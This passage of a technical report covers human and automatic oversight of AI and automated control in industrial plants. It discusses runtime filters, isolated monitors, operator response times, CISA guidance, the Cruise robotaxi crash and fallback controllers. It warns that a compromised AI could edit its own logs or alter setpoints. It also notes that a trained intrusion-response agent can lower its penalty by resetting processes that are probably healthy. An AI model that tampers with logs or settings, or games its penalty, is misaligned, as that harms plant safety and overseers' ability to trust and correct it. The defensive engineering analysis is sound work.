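This prevents an overflow at any level of demand. But at 1.0 m it allows only 0.008 m³/s, less than the town normally draws, so the water settles at 0.8 m and the controller can't reach its setpoint. Increasing a to 0.01 solves that problem but allows full power up to 1.5 m. A flow meter on the town's supply would let the filter use the actual demand, but it would add another instrument that could fail.

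The actuators must also be strong enough to carry out the filter's commands. Suppose a car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and a filter keeps its speed *v* below a constant *a* times its distance from a wall. To follow this limit as it approaches the wall, the car has to brake at *a* × *v*. At 20 m/s with *a* = 0.5 per second, that is 10 m/s², twice what the brakes can deliver. With *a* = 0.25 per second, the brakes are strong enough, but the filter starts slowing the car 80 m from the wall, although it could stop in 40 m. Whether a filter could contain the swings that Eslami and Yu found with gains that pass a stability check also depends on actuator strength.

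Singletary and colleagues account for actuator limits by building the safe region from a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can perform. Their software simulates this manoeuvre repeatedly during flight. A less effective manoeuvre makes the region smaller, so the filter intervenes earlier.

Separate limits can also require conflicting commands. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft heading for both the ground and restricted airspace. If each limit has its own backup, avoiding the ground first might take the aircraft into the restricted airspace. A combined backup could avoid both but costs more to develop and verify.

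### Late commands and compromised hosts

A runtime filter has to finish its calculation in time for the arm to react. Wilkinson and colleagues' computer took about 260 milliseconds to map the whole workspace in 1 cm cells, and a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 26 cm in that time. They cut the calculation to 8.5 milliseconds by using 3 cm cells for the whole space and 1 cm cells only around the task. The coarse cells overstate the size of obstacles, so the arm has less room to move outside the detailed area. The filter still can't handle an obstacle that moves too fast for the arm to avoid.

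A filter can also stop running. Suppose the tank's filter uses a = 0.01 and its computer freezes when the water is at 1.6 m and the pump is at full power. The water reaches the rim in 200 seconds. A watchdog, a timer that stops the pump when no new command arrives, would prevent the overflow, but a brief communication fault might then interrupt the town's supply. Nesti and colleagues' system similarly switches to the backup when a neural network misses its deadline.

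Like a residual monitor, a filter offers no protection if an intruder who controls its host can change or bypass it. Nesti and colleagues divide one chip between two isolated virtual machines. One runs the neural network under Linux, while the other runs the monitor and the backup controller and handles the sensors and actuators. An intruder in the Linux machine can propose a bad command but cannot send it directly to the actuators. In tests on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the backup prevented faults caused by the neural network.

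This arrangement saves the space and power of a second computer, but both parts depend on the same chip and on the hypervisor, the software that keeps them apart. Communication between them also adds delay, which engineers must include in the control loop's timing. Separate computers remove the shared chip, but identical software would still expose them to common-cause failures. *GURU* (2026) reports that the established defence in digital nuclear controls is to design the copies differently, which means paying for two designs and verifying both.

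Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards as well as runtime checks. The tank can keep its float switch at 1.8 m as a backup to a filter set to 1.7 m. The filter handles ordinary mistakes without interrupting the supply, and the switch still stops the pump if the filter's gauge, model or computer fails.

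## Operators, shutdown and return to conventional control

If the tank's runtime filter and float switch both fail, a person has to stop the pump. At full power the water takes 500 seconds to rise from 1.0 m to the rim. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, doubt a screen that may still show 1.0 m, work out the cause and successfully stop the pump.

### From alarm to switch

Suppose a separate gauge sounds an alarm at 1.2 m. The times below are invented but plausible for a small site.

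| Step | Time taken | Depth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The water reaches the alarm level | 100 s | 1.20 m |
| The operator picks out this alarm from several others | 60 s | 1.32 m |
| The screen shows 1.0 m, so a colleague goes to look at the tank | 120 s | 1.56 m |
| They decide that the PLC is at fault, not the alarm | 60 s | 1.68 m |
| The on-screen stop button fails, and the colleague walks to the pump's power switch | 120 s | 1.92 m |

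The people succeed with 40 seconds to spare. They need 360 seconds after the alarm, during which the water rises 0.72 m, so an alarm set above 1.28 m would come too late. An alarm at 1.9 m would give them 50 seconds.

A failure at any step can make the others ineffective. At Natanz, false displays kept operators from noticing the attack. In Ukraine in 2015, operators noticed the attack immediately but had no working controls. At Taum Sauk, staff knew the reading was wrong but misjudged by how much.

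People can also fail to act when the hazard is obvious and the remedy is within reach. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and was caught by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. This is one case, and Perez cites research showing that bystanders intervene in nine out of ten public conflicts. Still, installing a stop button in a plant doesn't guarantee that someone will press it.

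Perez also had two language models classify reports of harm involving AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of 1,213 incidents. In cases of physical harm where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical means. The 80% figure probably overstates how rarely people stop AI systems, because a stop that prevents harm is seldom reported as an incident.

### Milliseconds, seconds and minutes

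Operators cannot react fast enough to protect a generator on a power grid. In the Aurora test, a disconnected generator could fall half a cycle out of step with the grid in a quarter of a second. Protection therefore has to be automatic, though people can choose the protective relay's settings beforehand and repair any damage afterwards.

A driver might just have time to intervene when a false view of the lane steers the car off course. At 20 m/s, the car leaves its lane in 2.3 seconds. In an analysis released by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024), the engineering firm Exponent puts a driver's typical reaction time at 2.0 to 3.0 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for an expected one. A driver who is watching for trouble could therefore correct the steering, but one who trusts the automation may only be starting to react when the car leaves its lane.

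Operators controlling a tank have minutes to act, which is enough time to check a second source first. Requiring a person to approve each command is therefore reasonable for a reservoir's setpoint, but useless for a protective relay, which has to act before a person could respond.

### Alarms, trust and lost skill

More alarms do not necessarily help people notice a fault. Before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also found that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

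A rare alarm can be just as hard to act on if it is usually false. If a monitor raises one false alarm a day and a real attack happens once a year, only one alarm in 366 is real, so an operator who dismisses them all will almost always be right.

Automation can also make people less likely to check the instruments themselves. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it missed, while those without it caught 97% of the same events. Both groups had accurate instruments. The students had less at stake than plant operators do, so the gap may be smaller in a control room.

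Accidents outside the laboratory rarely have a single cause. After a Ford with partial automation hit stopped vehicles in Philadelphia, the NTSB concluded that the driver had probably relied on the automation too much. But the driver was also impaired, was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, and was probably using a phone.

Some skills fade faster than others when automation does most of the work. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills had mostly held up, but many had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. The sample is small, but the result suggests that operators need to practise diagnosing faults as well as working the valves.

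### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published the voluntary guidance on AI in industrial plants that earlier sections draw on. It warns that operators may lose manual skills, and that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before anyone notices. Its main recommendations on human control specify what a plant should have but leave important details to the owner.

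| What the agencies recommend | What the owner has to decide |
|---|---|
| Points at which a person must step in when AI changes control logic | Which changes need approval, and what happens while the AI waits |
| Logs of AI inputs, outputs and decisions, under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's | Who reviews the logs, and how soon |
| Thresholds for returning to control without AI | The thresholds |
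| Sending data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to it | How an AI outside the network may change a setting, if at all |
| Keeping language models out of safety decisions | Which decisions count as safety decisions |

The AI's separate identity in the logs is the most immediately useful of these. If the tank's setpoint changes to 1.4 m at three in the morning, staff need to know whether a colleague, the AI or someone using a stolen password changed it. The log should also be stored where the AI can't access it, because a compromised AI could otherwise edit it.

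The advice on data flows suits an AI that only makes recommendations. The flow readings leave the plant, the model forecasts demand, and an operator enters the new setpoint. An AI that adjusts gains through the parameter channel has to send data back into the plant, so it must either run inside the plant's network or have an exception to the advice. The agencies also want owners to limit active control by AI when no person is involved.

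CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but these decisions can be hard to recognise. Raising the tank's setpoint to 1.4 m to store more water looks like an operating decision, but it is also a safety decision because it cuts the time to an overflow from 500 seconds to 300.

In the guidance's example, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures. The targets are precise, such as 30 days' warning, 25% less downtime and using no more than 80% of the network's capacity. But the example gives no figure for when the company should stop using the AI, and the only requirement for false alarms is that they be "rare".

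Leaving the number out is reasonable because no single threshold could suit every plant, but a method for choosing it would have helped. For the tank, the owner can multiply the rate at which the water rises by the time people need, then subtract the result from the rim height, which gives 1.28 m. If the changeover is automatic and takes a second, the threshold can be much higher. In either case, the threshold should apply to readings from a gauge that the AI and its host can't alter, since a slipped or falsified reading might never reach it.

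### When stopping is dangerous

An escalator can usually stop at once without harm, though a sudden stop can injure riders. Perez contrasts it with a process plant, which must be shut down in sequence. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state", but Perez points out that such rules rarely define a safe state. Of the 40 laws and other governance documents in the review, only seven include a binding requirement that an AI system can be stopped, and none fully explains when it may restart.

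An aircraft has no safe stopped state until it has landed. If its autopilot fails, something else has to keep flying it.

A robot arm that loses power may drop what it is holding if its gripper needs power or air pressure to stay closed. Brakes can hold the arm still, but they will also hold it against a person it has pinned to a wall. The safe response then is to move the arm slowly away from the person, which requires power and a working controller.

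A furnace stays hot for hours after its burners go out. A button that cut all the power would also stop the cooling pumps, and the remaining heat could damage the equipment. Restarting is also hazardous because unburnt fuel may have collected inside, so staff have to clear it out with air before they relight the burners.

Disconnecting a generator protects the machine but leaves the others with more to supply. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses 5% of its generation, and the kinetic energy in its spinning machines equals five seconds of full output. Before any reserve responds, the frequency falls by

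60 × 0.05 / (2 × 5) = 0.3 Hz per second

An operator who suspects that several power stations are compromised can't safely disconnect them all at once. The grid's frequency would fall to between half a hertz and one hertz below normal within two or three seconds, and at that level grids commonly begin to cut off customers automatically.

### The Cruise robotaxi, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. That driver fled. The Cruise car braked too late, hit her at about 30 km/h and ran over her. It stopped, then drove forward with her underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together this timeline from the investigation that Cruise commissioned.

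| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect, with the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software registers a wheel problem and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 m |

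Pulling over after a collision was a safety function. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on factors such as where on the car the collision happened and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had nowhere to pull over to, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

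In STPA's terms, the car gave a command that created the hazard, though the same command would have been sensible after a light knock from another car. Engineers call the resulting stop a "minimal risk condition", although in this case the car's first stop was safer. Koopman stresses that the term overstates how safe the car is, since it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

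The car had enough information to justify waiting before it drove on. Its software had treated the obstacle ahead as possibly a person. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify or track them. Exponent found that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

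Remote supervision could not have prevented the second movement. The car stopped for only a twentieth of a second, and the staff connected when it was already moving again. Koopman argues that after a collision the car should have waited for them before moving. They could have connected within a few seconds, though they would have needed longer to understand the video. A stopped car can block an ambulance or cause another crash, and Koopman notes that Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars. But a short delay for one damaged car is worth it to find out whether someone is under it.

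Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and said the updated version would have kept the car still. It estimated a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The fleet had driven just over five million miles, so this estimate depends heavily on simulation. Koopman advises readers to assume that the investigation's reports present the company as favorably as possible.

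### Handing back control

Returning the tank from an AI to a conventional controller can cause a sudden change in the pump's flow, even when both work correctly. Suppose the conventional controller computes

u = 0.01 + 0.05 e + I

where e is how far the water is below the setpoint and I is a running total that grows by 0.0005 e each second. The AI has kept the water 1 cm low for an hour, with the pump matching the town's demand of 0.01 m³/s. If the idle controller has been adding up that error all the while, I has reached 0.018. At the handover, the pump jumps from 0.01 to 0.0285 m³/s, nearly full power.

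To prevent this, the idle controller can keep resetting its running total to fit the command that the pump is actually receiving:

I = actual command − 0.01 − 0.05 e

Here that gives −0.0005, so the controller's first command is 0.01 m³/s and any correction follows gradually. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

A bumpless transfer, which starts the conventional controller at the AI's last command, is the wrong choice when that command was harmful. If staff take over from a compromised AI that is running the pump at full power with the water at 1.4 m, a bumpless transfer starts the conventional controller at full power too, and the water rises another 7 cm before it starts to fall. If the integral term (I) is reset to zero instead, the controller stops the pump at once. The handover therefore needs two modes, a smooth one for planned changes and one for emergencies that starts from a command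 known to be safe.

The backup also needs its own setpoint and gains, stored where the AI can't change them. Otherwise it may take over with a setpoint of 2.1 m and flood the site even though it is working properly. Its settings can also go out of date, for example if the pump has worn since someone last tuned the backup.

Like a safety trip, a backup that rarely runs can have a fault that nobody notices, so staff have to test it regularly. Running the plant on the backup for an afternoon both tests the equipment and gives operators practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC also want plants to write down how to bypass or replace an AI system, and to ask suppliers for a way to disable AI features.

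### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

The recovery from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid is the best evidence that manual fallback can work under pressure. Crews restored power within about six hours by closing the breakers by hand.

At Kyivoblenergo, one of the three companies, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Idaho National Laboratory puts the total for all three companies at roughly 53.

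The crews could close the breakers by hand because the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era (Behr and Sobczak, 2016). The operator of a more modern grid might have removed those controls to save money. The attack had also left the breakers and transformers intact. This mattered because closing a breaker by hand would not have helped if the equipment behind it had burned out.

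Restoring the supply was much quicker than restoring normal operation. At least seven weeks after the attack, ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, reported that all the affected companies were still running "under constrained operations". Full recovery of the computer systems took months, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. A plant that plans for manual control should therefore have enough trained people to sustain it for weeks.

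### A defence that reboots machinery

People respond too slowly to some attacks, so researchers are also trying to automate the response. The automated defence is then another controller that can disturb the plant. Le and Stadler (*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, 2026) trained an agent to decide when to reset parts of an emulated site with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks.

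Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of network traffic and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then reset one computer, reset one tank's process, reset everything, or take no action. A reset restarts the equipment and changes its address and passwords, which removes the intruder's access but can interrupt the process.

The agent learned by minimising a total penalty. Each 30-second period adds 10 points for a corrupted tank process and 3.5 for a computer that the intruder has fully explored. Resetting a computer adds 2 points, resetting a tank process 3 and resetting everything 12. If resetting a tank process prevents one period of corruption, it lowers the expected total when the chance that the process is corrupted exceeds 30%. If it prevents two periods, the threshold is 15%. The agent can therefore lower its expected total by resetting processes that are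 probably healthy.

Le and Stadler collected 14 days of traffic to learn how attacks affect the counts, then trained the agent in a simulation. They tested it on the emulated site against three styles of attacker, with 20 runs of 50 minutes each. The best version performed almost as well as an agent that was told exactly what the intruder had done. But that version relies on a model of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, and a real intruder may behave differently.

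The bigger gap is that the agent's model omits the water level and describes each tank only as normal or corrupted. A reset carries a 3-point penalty whether the water is at 1.0 m or 1.9 m. If the pump keeps its last command while the PLC restarts, and that command was full power, a tank at 1.9 m overflows in 50 seconds. If the pump stops instead, a nearly empty tank could run dry. An intruder who learned which traffic triggers a reset could also provoke one at the worst moment without reaching the PLC.

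Le and Stadler say they have not yet considered operational safety, and plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial testbed. At a minimum, the agent would need the water level as an input and a rule against resets that would be unsafe for the tank. Pogorelec suggests showing operators only the agent's estimate of how far an intruder has got. That would give them a reason to doubt a normal-looking screen, and leave the decision to restart a pump with someone who can check the tank.
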